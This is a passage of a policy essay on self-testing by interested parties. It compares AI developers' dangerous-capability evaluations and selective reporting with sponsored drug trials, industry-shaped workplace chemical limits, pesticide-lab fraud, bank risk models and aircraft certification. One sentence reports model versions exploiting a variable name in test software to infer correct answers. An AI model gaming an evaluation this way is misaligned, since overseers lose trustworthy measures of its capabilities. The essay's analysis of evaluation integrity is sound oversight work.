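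Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably fell short of the threshold, and they may well be right. But this kind of evidence depends heavily on the developer's judgment about which experts to pick, how many are enough, and how much weight to give the chemist who scored the model at zero. The expert sessions generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards, for the good reason that the normal version would refuse many requests. That choice probably made the model look less capable. Anthropic suspects that the earlier version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the finished model does, which made it slightly less confident in the verdict.

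The RNA test involved a similar choice. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing time and a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50 at public prices. Its results improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it a day, twice as many tokens and reports on eight attempts by an older model. Anthropic published both sets of results, so readers can compare them.

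### How honest choices add up to a wrong answer

Suppose a team has five equally defensible versions of a test. Each measures the model's ability correctly on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one unit. If the team reports only the lowest of the five scores, that score will be 1.16 units too low on average. A model half a unit over the limit will then appear, on average, to be about two-thirds of a unit under it.

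| Test versions run | Average shortfall of the lowest score | Chance that a model half a unit over the limit appears under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 98% |

A team can bias its results without running five tests and publishing the lowest, as in this example. A critic could say that doing so is close to fraud and that professionals would not do it. Suppose instead that the team accepts any score below the limit, but checks a score above it for mistakes, finds something to improve and runs the test once more. Each step is good practice, since unexpected results deserve a second look. But because the team never rechecks the results it likes, the chance of clearing the model rises from 31% to 52%, the same as if it had run two versions and reported the lower score.

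The real effect could be smaller, because versions of a test often share errors, for example when they all use the same weak tools. If half of the variance in the error is common to all five versions, the average shortfall drops from 1.16 to 0.82 units. Reporting every version removes the shortfall. If the errors are independent, the average of all five scores would wrongly clear the model only 13% of the time.

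Singh and colleagues showed the same effect when a developer wants a high score instead of a low one. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in Chatbot Arena without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was consistent with chance. A company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places.

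### What drug trials show

Arithmetic can show how selective reporting would affect results, but not how often people with a stake in the result report selectively. Medicine has much better evidence on this than AI does, because many drugs have each been tested in trials with different funders.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with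 their results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83).

The Cochrane reviewers checked whether the sponsored studies were badly done. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies on the usual signs of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments or kept track of them afterwards. The sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and staff from knowing who had received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checks for bias could not explain the industry's favourable results. An AI developer could likewise run each test carefully and still end up with a biased set of findings.

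A test for dangerous ability is more like a study of a drug's side effects than a study of its benefits, and the review's evidence is weakest on side effects. Only four papers compared findings about harm. They gave a ratio of 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so the effect on those findings could be large or absent.

The comparison is also flawed, because companies might sponsor trials of better drugs or test their products against weaker rivals. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives but had different funders. Wyeth's drug Effexor worked better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its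 manufacturer sponsored the trial.

Most of that gap disappeared once Oostrom added unpublished trials, because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The sponsors' trials did not differ noticeably in length, dose or type of patient. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance. Other things changed in those years too, but the pattern fits the idea that companies find it harder to leave out a trial that is on the public record.

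Publishing the plan may not be enough. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Across all these trials, the share was 90% where the full protocol was available and 84% where it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heavily cited trials are probably more successful than most, so these figures don't measure bias, but they also don't show that making the protocol available made favourable results rarer.

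If an AI developer's staff try a test or a version of the model and then leave it out of the system card, the omission is like an unpublished trial. Journal editors can refuse to publish a trial that wasn't registered, but no editor can block a system card because the developer failed to register its tests. Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024.

Unlike drug companies, AI developers are exposed to their own products, which gives them a practical reason to want accurate results, at least privately. A drug company can profit from a flattering trial without taking the drug. An AI developer uses its own models every day and gives them access to its code and computers, so if it underestimates how dangerous one is, it may be the first to be harmed. This exposure is less of a reason to publish the results, and it matters less for biological weapons, where other people would suffer most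 of the harm.

### Why readers can't simply subtract the bias

Readers who know that developers' tests lean one way can correct for it only if they also know how large the lean is. If a reader knew that a company had run five independent versions of a test and reported the lowest score, they could add 1.16 units and be right on average. But a reader who sees only one score doesn't know whether the company ran one version or ten, so the right correction could be anything from zero to 1.54 units. If readers apply the same correction to every company's results, they treat a careful developer unfairly and reduce its reward for being careful.

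The defenders' best reply is that outsiders have caught errors. SecureBio's harder test revealed o3's improvement, and researchers with better tools overturned Meta's low hacking scores. Both groups could do this because they had access to the models. But capability thresholds are supposed to guide decisions before release. The public also usually gets a model with its safeguards on, so an outsider testing its knowledge of weapons may only measure how often it refuses.

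Some mistakes are almost impossible to see from outside. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly. Its staff also read the records of a protein test and found that some versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the software to work out how many answers were right. OpenAI disclosed both problems, but a reader with only the scores would probably have missed them.

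As a compromise, Reed and colleagues suggest that a company could show an independent third party the details it can't safely publish. The third party would then state publicly whether the elicitation was good enough. This would help with the parts of the process the third party sees, but it wouldn't show whether the company had run other tests unless the third party also saw the complete list of tests.

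### The case for letting developers test

Developers can test many versions of a model during training, remove its refusals, read its reasoning, watch thousands of colleagues use it and start testing months before release. Outsiders usually can't do these things, and their schedules can be tight. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute says its quickest automated tests took a few days to run and one to two weeks to complete and report, while thorough work with experts or human volunteers could take several weeks.

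The institute also thought that the science was too young for independent evaluators to certify a model as safe, and that its own elicitation fell far short of what a determined attacker might achieve. An outside evaluator with no reason to want a low score may still get one if it has too little time or the wrong version of the model, and that score can give false reassurance. Handing all the testing to outsiders would remove the developer's bias but introduce errors from limited time and access, and outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest of their own.

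This is a strong argument for letting developers run tests, but a weaker one for letting them judge the results alone. Running a test may require the model's weights and expensive computers, while judging the results requires the test records and enough expertise and time to read them. A company could therefore run the tests itself and share the judging with others.

Defenders also point out that a company could face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers if a model it had wrongly cleared helped someone carry out an attack. This risk should deter false assurance fairly well for hacking, where victims may notice an attack within days and investigators can sometimes trace the tools. It is a weaker deterrent for rare disasters. A developer could wrongly clear ten models for biological risk and never be found out, because nobody happened to misuse them. If a disaster did happen,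 the damage could far exceed the company's assets, so the prospect of paying for it would deter the company less than the size of the harm would justify.

Finally, many of the people who run these tests took the job because they were afraid of what AI could do. They may look harder for danger than a contractor would, and they can object, resign or go public if managers ignore them. That makes deliberate deception harder to organise. It does less to prevent unintentional bias, because doctors who run drug trials also care about their patients and their trials can still be biased. Concern about safety can even lead testers towards the answer that suits the company. An employee who believes that their company is more careful than its rivals has both a moral and a financial reason to want it to stay ahead, and may see unnecessary delay as dangerous.

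## Workplace chemical limits built on company data

American industrial hygienists, who measure and control workplace hazards, began writing exposure limits for chemicals in the 1940s. An exposure limit is the highest concentration of a substance that a standard allows or recommends. The hygienists wanted to protect workers, but much of what they knew came from companies that would have to pay for stricter limits. Many of their limits became law, and critics later reexamined the evidence behind them.

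### How a voluntary list became law

The hygienists belonged to the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), founded in 1938. Despite its name, it is a private, voluntary body with no formal ties to the US government, though its first members were federal, state and local officials. In 1942 one of its committees published figures for 63 substances and warned readers not to treat them as recommended safe concentrations (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011, *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*). The committee began issuing annual lists in 1946, and the figures became known as Threshold Limit Values. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* now defines them as concentrations that nearly all workers should be able to breathe day after day, over a working lifetime, without harm to their health.

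The committee had few sources of data except industry. The federal government did not broadly regulate workplace hazards until 1971, and university researchers relied on companies for funding and for their students' jobs. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, report that even in the 1980s the committee had only $30,000 a year and spent most of it on travel to meetings.

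Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who chaired the committee in the 1960s and 1970s, complained that companies gave it too little information. In 1964 he started announcing planned changes in advance to prompt them to respond. Several did, and their data led to nine of that year's 23 new entries. In 1969 he still called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic".

By 1968 the list covered about 400 substances. Paustenbach and his co-authors give the basis for 414 limits. The committee had based 38% of them on industrial experience, meaning what companies and others had observed in workplaces, and 11% on experiments on volunteers. Another 27% were based on animal tests, and 24% on comparisons with similar chemicals.

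The hygienists had written the list for professionals who would use their own judgement, not for legal enforcement. But the US government applied the 1968 list to its contractors, and a 1970 law gave the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) two years to adopt existing standards. OSHA made almost the whole list binding on employers.

OSHA tried to update its limits in 1989, again relying mainly on the hygienists' figures. It left out 42 substances for which the government's research institute had recommended limits, solely because the hygienists had not set any. Some companies challenged the new rule, and a court overturned it in 1992 (Castleman and Ziem, 1994, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*).

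### What companies told the committee

For their 1988 paper, Castleman and Ziem went through the 1986 edition of the *Documentation*, the book in which ACGIH explains each limit. Wherever it cited unpublished information from a company, they judged whether that information had been important in setting the limit or deciding whether the substance caused cancer. They judged it important for 104 substances, more than a sixth of the total. For 15 of these, the committee had relied on unpublished company information alone. Castleman and Ziem had no fixed rule for what counted as important, and they expected other experts to produce a slightly different list.

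They then looked for the original documents in government files and asked ACGIH and the companies for copies, but found far fewer than half. Stokinger told them that some of the information had come by telephone. For 25 of the substances, the *Documentation* named the person who supplied the information but not that person's employer.

Unpublished company research can be sound, and Rohm and Haas sent detailed animal studies of both chemicals in question. Other claims had less evidence behind them. The *Documentation* cited observations in the rubber industry that zinc stearate dust had done no harm over many years, but B.F. Goodrich, the source, said that nobody had carried out an organised study of the workers. The book also reported that a DuPont experiment with an iron compound had killed none of six rats, but left out that all six had atrophied testicles. Castleman and Ziem could not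 tell whether DuPont or the committee had omitted this.

### Lead in petrol

Company data could quickly change the committee's limits, as it did for two lead compounds used in petrol. Tetraethyl lead had poisoned many of the workers who made it in the 1920s, and staff at DuPont called one plant "the House of the Butterflies" because they hallucinated there. In 1963 the committee set a limit for tetraethyl lead of 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre of air, mainly because industry representatives said the Ethyl Corporation kept to that level without apparent harm. The committee set the same limit for tetramethyl lead in 1967.

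Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's top medical expert, then wrote to Stokinger in confidence and urged him to quietly drop both limits. Kehoe wrote that he would not expose workers to that concentration "for any reason whatever", and that nobody in the industry was doing so. The committee kept the limits. In January 1968 it announced that it was considering lowering them, partly to push the companies into producing data.

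On 1 April a DuPont employee, A. L. Linch, reported results from workers who had breathed average concentrations as high as 0.121 milligrams of tetraethyl lead or 0.179 of tetramethyl lead. He said the average amount of lead in their urine was not significantly above "a high normal". The committee met over the next two days and raised the limit for tetraethyl lead by a third, to 0.10, and doubled the limit for tetramethyl lead, to 0.15. The *Documentation* never identified Linch's employer. Castleman and Ziem found no written report from him and concluded that he had probably telephoned.

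The timing suggests that Linch's report changed the committee's mind. Urinary lead is a real measure of exposure, and the new limits were below the highest averages he had reported, so the committee did not simply approve DuPont's existing practices. But it relaxed the stricter limits it had been considering based on a report that outsiders could not examine.

Two years earlier, in safety subcommittee minutes dated 1 September 1966, DuPont's staff had written that giving ACGIH data was particularly important where "Du Pont feels that the TLV presently is too low" (quoted in Castleman and Ziem, 1994). This is direct evidence that a company saw its data as a way to raise limits. It is not evidence of fraud, because a company with data showing that a limit is too strict has good reason to send it.

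The problem comes from companies sending data mainly when a limit is too strict. Suppose half the limits on a list are too strict and half are too lax, and companies supply data only on the ones that are too strict. Every change the committee makes could then be correct, and the list as a whole would still become less protective. The committee lowered most of its limits in the long run, so other evidence must have supported stricter ones.

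### Company scientists on the committee

From 1970, scientists from Dow and later DuPont worked with the committee. Officially they were nonvoting consultants, but they often drafted the case for a limit on their own employer's product. Castleman and Ziem later used minutes and other records to count more than 40 Dow products assigned to the Dow toxicologist Theodore Torkelson and 20 DuPont products assigned to two DuPont employees. Companies often knew more about these chemicals than anyone else, which was a reason to ask their scientists for data, but not to have them draft the limits.

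Torkelson disclosed the risks of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, but also helped delay a stricter limit. In 1961, when the limit was 500 parts per million (ppm), he published animal tests showing effects at 100 ppm and recommended a limit of 50. The committee proposed that figure a few years later. But at a meeting in 1966, company representatives told Stokinger that 50 might be too low, and the committee put off the change at Torkelson's suggestion. It adopted 200 ppm in 1971.

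In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer, and that animals had developed similar tumours at 50 ppm. OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm that year, and the industry met it and soon resumed its growth. The committee settled on 5 ppm in 1977. A company scientist had made the early case for a lower limit, and company pressure had helped to delay it.

### Did the limits follow harm or current practice?

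Castleman and Ziem showed where the committee got its information, but not whether the resulting limits protected people. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) examined that question using published human studies that the committee had cited. For the 1976 list, they found usable figures on 158 groups exposed to 70 substances. The median group had only 10 or 11 people. They repeated the analysis for the 1986 list, but included only groups exposed at or below the limit.

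| | 1976 list | 1986 list |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed at or below the limit | 2,706 | 3,238 |
| Share who had adverse effects | 17% | 14% |
| Variation in effects that exposure, as a multiple of the limit, accounts for | 0.5% | 17% |
| Variation in limits that the exposures in the studies account for | 26% | 61% |

For a limit that is supposed to keep "nearly all workers" safe, 14% or 17% is a lot of people to be affected. Roach and Rappaport also found that the limits corresponded more closely to the exposures in the studies than to the harm. They concluded that many limits reflected what the committee thought industry could achieve.

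The link between limits and exposures is weaker evidence than it looks. Factories need to keep a deadly gas at a much lower concentration than a mild one, so limits and exposures would rise and fall together even if the committee had thought only about health. The shares of people affected are rough, because they mix slight throat irritation with disease and include people who might have had the same symptoms anyway. One group of 1,182 workers, of whom 4% were affected, made up nearly half of the 1976 total. Without that group, the share rises from 17% to 27%.

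Roach and Rappaport's comparison of the limits with the original papers is more convincing. They obtained papers on 28 substances, and for 21 of them the papers reported adverse effects below the limit. For example, the committee had set a limit of 0.1 ppm for chlorine dioxide to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis. In the factory study it cited, 7 of 12 workers had slight bronchitis at concentrations below 0.1 ppm.

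Stokinger argued in 1968 that long industrial experience gave "realistic" limits and avoided the large safety factors that made companies over-engineer their plants. Considering cost can be reasonable, and American law lets OSHA consider feasibility. But the committee's chairman in 1988 described the limits as health-based. A worker who read only the official definition would not have known that the committee might also have weighed what factories could manage.

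### The replies

Stokinger replied in 1988 that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm where exposures stayed at or below the limits. Few studies had measured both exposure and health, so the lack of known cases was weak evidence. One possible counterexample was a group of Dow workers exposed to benzene. Castleman and Ziem reported that four of them had died of one type of leukaemia, compared with an expected 0.9 deaths. An OSHA scientist estimated the group's average exposure at 5.5 ppm, while the hygienists' limit was 10 ppm. Four deaths are few, and some workers' exposures may have been far above the average, but the figures hardly support Stokinger's confidence. The 1986 *Documentation* still cited unpublished work from 1975 as showing no excess deaths in the same workforce.

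Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and another former chairman, partly agreed with the critics. When he retired in 1975, he complained to Stokinger that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action. In his published reply to Castleman and Ziem in 1988, he hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants, as Roach and Rappaport note. This is one man's judgement of his colleagues, but it carries some weight because he had worked alongside these consultants for years.

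Dennis Paustenbach defended the early hygienists in a 1990 editorial. *ACGIH* (Hamilton, 1996), a post to an online discussion group, quotes the editorial's closing argument that the committee had invited criticism and published its methods, and that by modern standards its members would look like "zealots" for protecting workers. Paustenbach may have been right about their motives. But the critics' main evidence was missing documents and limits that conflicted with the studies cited for them, and a sincere committee could have been responsible for both.

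Paustenbach and colleagues make a better case when they compare the limits with having no limits, since an imperfect limit can still save lives if employers would otherwise have done nothing. They argue that workplace limits spared millions of people serious harm, and that large companies usually reduced exposures when they expected a limit to be lowered. They accept that the safety record is debatable for chemicals that had limits before 1980 and later proved to cause cancer.

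ACGIH published operating procedures for the committee in 1989, and by 1993 Rappaport was crediting it with formal protections against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem argued in 1994 that these protections were weak. Members who thought they might have a conflict were supposed to discuss it with the chair. But members did not have to disclose their consulting income, even to ACGIH, and no rule explicitly barred them from working on a client's product.

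ACGIH had also removed the unpublished company communications from its *Documentation* and cited only published work. But for 85% of the substances whose entries it revised in 1991, the committee had not reviewed the limit itself in the previous five years. So most of the limits based on the old references stayed in place.

### One solvent, from 20 ppm to 0.1

A company-funded report on 1-bromopropane, a solvent used to clean metal and electronics, recommended a higher limit than the hygienists at ACGIH later set. The risk-assessment firm TERA recommended 20 ppm in 2004, in work funded by Albemarle, which sold the solvent, and another company, Ameribrom. TERA disclosed the funding and let the sponsors check the report for technical accuracy, but stated that the conclusions were its own. ACGIH set a limit of 10 ppm in 2005 and had cut it to 0.1 ppm by 2014.

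*Summary of 10 chemicals reviewed by Dourson and his firm TERA*, from the advocacy group EDF, therefore describes TERA's figure as 200 times less protective than the hygienists' later one. The hygienists' figures also appear in two government documents: Michigan DEQ lists the 10 ppm limit and the proposal to lower it, and ATSDR's *Regulations, Advisories, and Guidelines* gives the new limit of 0.1 ppm. California set a limit between the two, at 5 ppm, and NIOSH (2016), a draft from the government's workplace research institute, proposed 0.3 ppm.

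| Year | Body | Limit, ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | EPA, proposed | 25 |
| 2004 | TERA, funded by two companies | 20 |
| 2005 | ACGIH | 10 |
| 2010 | California | 5 |
| 2014 | ACGIH | 0.1 |
| 2016 | NIOSH, proposed | 0.3 |

The 200-fold gap arose because TERA's and ACGIH's figures differed twofold in 2004–05 and ACGIH then cut its figure a hundredfold. New evidence can explain most of that cut. OEHHA (2023), a review by California's health-hazard agency, lists 2010 studies of exposed workers and a two-year animal study from 2011. Among 60 factory workers, the lowest exposure linked to harm was 1.28 ppm, according to Haz-Map, a database of workplace hazards. Some of the workers had lost feeling for vibration in their toes and had fewer red blood cells. The animal study, by a government programme, found tumours in rodents. AIHA's *Occupational Exposure to 1-Bromopropane* (2016) explains that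 NIOSH chose its figure to keep the extra risk of lung cancer to about 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year career.

Judged against the worker study, ACGIH's 2005 limit was about eight times too high even with no safety margin, and TERA's was about 16 times too high. Neither group had that study when it chose its limit.

Funding might explain the twofold difference, but so might scientific judgment, since scientists who weigh the same studies differently can easily arrive at limits a factor of two apart. EPA had proposed a laxer limit than TERA's in 2003. A decade later, the limits set by ACGIH and NIOSH, neither of which worked for the solvent's makers, still differed threefold.

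EDF lists nine other chemicals, and TERA's figure for each was less protective than those EDF compared it with. Ten cases are more suggestive than one, but EDF chose them to criticise the firm, and some of the ratios depend heavily on the comparison. For the solvent 1,4-dioxane, EDF gives a 1,000-fold gap if regulators accept one extra cancer case in a million people, but only a 10-fold gap if they accept one in 10,000.

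Funding can also influence which studies exist. A company that sells a solvent has little commercial reason to pay for a two-year cancer test that might lower its limit. An assessor can read every available study fairly and still set a lax limit because nobody has run that test.

### What carries over to AI

Like the chemical companies, AI developers know more than anyone else about their products, and they decide what to tell outsiders. A developer that investigates a threshold mainly when it seems too strict could make a series of reasonable changes that all loosen it. Outsiders could check for this more easily if developers kept the evidence behind each change and published evidence that a threshold was too lax. Castleman and Ziem could not make this kind of check for many chemicals because the letters were gone or had never existed.

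Lawmakers who adopt company-written thresholds could also copy the gaps in them. OSHA left out 42 chemicals because a private committee had not set limits for them. A law built on Anthropic's list of thresholds would have no threshold specifically for cyberattacks.

Just as the hygienists mixed health and feasibility in their limits, an AI developer may set a threshold where it can afford the safeguards and describe it as the point where the danger begins. Developers would help by stating these two points separately. Anthropic partly does this by listing what it will do on its own in a different list from what it recommends for the whole industry.

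In other ways the conflict is easier to see in AI. Threshold Limit Values carried the name of a conference of "governmental" hygienists, so employers and regulators could easily mistake company evidence for an independent view. Readers don't need to search old minutes to learn that OpenAI wrote its own thresholds. But an AI developer may face stronger pressure to set lenient thresholds. Unlike a chemical limit, which applied to every employer that used the substance, a developer's threshold binds only that developer, so a strict one can put it behind its rivals.

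Mistakes in AI thresholds may also be harder to correct. Vinyl chloride did not change between 1961 and 1974, so scientists could keep testing it, and sick workers eventually showed that the limit was wrong. AI developers replace their models within months, so a wrongly cleared model may be replaced before anyone discovers the mistake. OSHA's limit of 1 ppm came 13 years after Torkelson's recommendation, and AI developers have been publishing thresholds for only about a quarter of that time.

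## Pesticide laboratories, banks and aircraft makers that tested themselves

The hygienists who set Threshold Limit Values could ask companies for data but could not demand it. Regulators of pesticides, banks and aircraft can demand evidence, inspect the records behind it and punish a firm for lying. They still leave much of the testing to the firm, which has the product, the specialists and the money. All three arrangements have gone wrong, in ways that depended on who designed the test, who could see the raw records and what the firm risked by reporting a false result.

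### Industrial Bio-Test

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must give EPA studies of the pesticide's effects on people and the environment. EPA uses them to decide whether to allow it and how much residue may remain on food. The company pays for the studies and often hires a laboratory to run them.

Industrial Bio-Test (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest of these laboratories in the early 1970s. *Faking It*, a 1983 magazine investigation by Schneider, reported that IBT had run about 22,000 toxicology studies, by one estimate more than a third of all those in the country. Staff called one of its animal rooms "the Swamp" because a faulty watering system soaked the cages and flooded the floor. During one two-year study, 80% of the animals in that room died.

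Much of Schneider's account comes from grand jury testimony. Philip Smith, a technician, described a study of two farm chemicals in which so many mice died that a manager ordered 1,000 replacements and told staff not to record them. The manager then gave Smith a table showing almost no early deaths. When a Canadian agency asked for the raw data on individual animals, Smith spent more than half his time for several months inventing a numbering system that matched the table. The agency couldn't tell from a mailed list whether the mice had existed.

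Some clients seem to have been victims. IBT ended a two-year study for the drug company Syntex two months early, and Syntex found out only when the FDA told it years later. But prosecutors said that a Monsanto toxicologist, Paul Wright, moved to IBT, supervised tests of a Monsanto antibacterial chemical, and then went back to Monsanto. After returning, they said, he wrote parts of IBT's final report and pressed an IBT scientist to withdraw a finding that the chemical shrank rats' testicles.

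FDA investigators uncovered the fraud in 1976. In October 1983, a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and lying to the government (EPA, 1983). Investigators threw out several hundred studies, and companies had to retest hundreds of chemicals, according to *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing arm. Many of the products were already on sale. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reported that EPA threatened to suspend its approval of pesticides whose makers missed the deadline.

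### Good Laboratory Practice

FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice. EPA adopted similar rules in 1983 and extended them in 1989 to nearly all research submitted to support a pesticide. The current text, eCFR's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989), would make most of IBT's methods harder to hide.

Before a study starts, its director must sign a written protocol that gives the doses, the measurements and the planned statistical method. The sponsor, usually the manufacturer, approves it. Staff can change the protocol, but they must record each change and the reason for it. They write down results as they get them, and any correction must leave the original entry readable. The laboratory keeps the raw data for at least five years after the results go to EPA, and longer if the sponsor still holds a permit based on that data.

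Each laboratory also needs a quality assurance unit, whose members can't work on the studies they check. The unit compares the final report with the raw data and keeps a master list of every study at the laboratory, arranged by substance. Government inspectors can see and copy the study records, but not normally the unit's notes on problems. The EPA disregards data from a laboratory that refuses inspection. A company that falsely states that a study followed the rules can lose its permit and face prosecution.

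Inspections have been rare. GAO found that from 2009 to 2013 EPA inspected 51 to 80 of about 1,400 eligible laboratories a year. At that rate an average laboratory would be inspected once every 18 to 27 years, although EPA gave priority to those that had submitted many studies. EPA did most inspections after it had decided on the pesticide, and by 2013 the programme had only four inspectors. Laboratories wanted more inspections, because some foreign regulators and customers would not accept their work without proof that they followed the rules.

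Inspections can still catch misconduct. In 2024 Indian authorities inspected Palamur Biosciences, a laboratory in Telangana, and found possible falsification. EPA (2024) then stopped accepting the laboratory's studies.

### Honest records of a weak test

A laboratory can follow all these rules and still run a study that is unlikely to find harm. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues made this objection about bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen, in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008). American and European regulators had given much more weight to two industry-funded studies that followed the rules than to hundreds of academic studies that did not.

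One study that the FDA relied on used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen. These rats needed more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill before they showed the effects being studied. In two other industry studies, researchers gave animals a powerful oestrogenic drug to check that the test could detect such effects. The drug had no effect, so the absence of harm from bisphenol A proved little.

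A reply, *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, argued that Good Laboratory Practice is the only international legal framework that combines quality standards with government inspections and severe penalties. In *Good Laboratory Practices*, a response to a separate group of critics, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) wrote that they did not object to the rules' original purpose of reducing fraud. Both sides have a point. The rules require researchers to justify their choice of animal in the protocol, but not to choose one sensitive enough to reveal the harm.

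Saved records at least let someone else check the analysis, as happened with the insecticide chlorpyrifos. In 1998 a laboratory working for the manufacturer reported that low and medium doses had no effect on the brains of rat pups. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean used freedom of information laws to get the full report for their 2018 paper, *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*. From the raw data, they calculated that one brain region, the cerebellum, was 8–11% shorter relative to brain weight in pups given those doses. The laboratory had averaged its results across brain regions, which can hide damage to one of them. The EPA had called this approach an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data" but apparently did not make the company correct it.

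The reanalysis is not conclusive. Each group had only six animals of each sex, and Mie and colleagues focused on the cerebellum after seeing a possible effect in the published summary. The *Letter to the editor regarding "safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"* objected that regulators in several countries had reviewed and accepted the study. That is weak reassurance, since part of the complaint was that regulators had missed the problem. But both sides of this dispute can examine the numbers, whereas Castleman and Ziem could often find no record of what a chemical company had told the hygienists.

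Good records also don't help if a company withholds a whole study from a regulator. Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, identified 35 studies of effects on the developing brain that companies had given to EPA and whose European files were available. Companies had not given nine of these studies to the European authorities, although European law required them to. Mie and Rudén judged that seven of the nine had affected, or could have affected, a regulatory decision.

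They suggest comparing each application with laboratories' lists of completed studies. They also want authorities, not companies, to commission the studies. An experiment in India gives this some support. Pollution auditors there reported more accurately when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks generally want to hold less of it than regulators would like. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international minimums using the formula:

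required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Under the committee's first standard, from 1988, nearly all loans to companies had a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a safe company as to a risky one. Basel II, published in 2004, let a bank calculate the weights from its own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The committee set the formula for turning an estimate into a weight, and the national supervisor had to approve the bank's model. More accurate weights were supposed to make banks safer, but lower estimates also reduced the capital a bank needed.

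Under Basel II's standard assumptions about the length of a loan and the loss after a default, a €100 million loan to a company with a 1% chance of default has a risk weight of about 92% and a capital requirement of €7.4 million. If the bank underestimates the chance of default as 0.5%, the risk weight falls to 70% and the capital requirement to €5.6 million, about a quarter less.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used data on individual loans to examine what happened after Germany adopted Basel II in 2007. Banks that chose to use models moved their loans onto the new system in stages, so the same bank often had some loans under its own model and others under the traditional weights. The researchers could therefore compare loans at the same bank, in the same economy.

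In a 2016 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. An error of that size would matter a great deal in the worked example above. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under the model-based system, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported to regulators.

The newness of the models and the unexpected financial crisis of 2008 do not seem to fully explain the error. An earlier paper, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in the estimates for loans that stayed under the traditional approach. The 2022 paper found that underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it. A recession alone would not produce either pattern. The evidence comes from one country in the first years of the system, so it does not show how large the bias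 is today.

The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with the output floor, part of the final Basel III rules. A bank can still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans with a standard weight of 100%:

| Average weight from the bank's model | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
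|---|---|---|
| 80% | €6.4 billion | €6.4 billion |
| 60% | €4.8 billion | €5.8 billion |
| 50% | €4.0 billion | €5.8 billion |

Once a bank's average weight is below 72.5%, lowering its estimates further saves it nothing. Lowering the average from 80% to 73% can still save it almost €0.6 billion, so the floor limits the reward for optimistic estimates without removing it. The floor also raises the requirement for a bank whose loans really are safe enough to justify an average below 72.5%.

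The European Union started applying the floor in 2025 at 50%. It raised the figure to 55% for 2026 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some relief lasting longer. Britain is due to start in January 2027. The United States had already gone further. Under a 2010 law, its largest banks must also meet their requirements using standard weights, so a bank's model can raise its requirement but not lower it.

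### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. The agency writes the safety standards, and the manufacturer tests and analyses its design against them. American law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing has run this work through an internal organisation since 2009. At the time of the 737 MAX, the organisation had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The members acted on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid and managed them.

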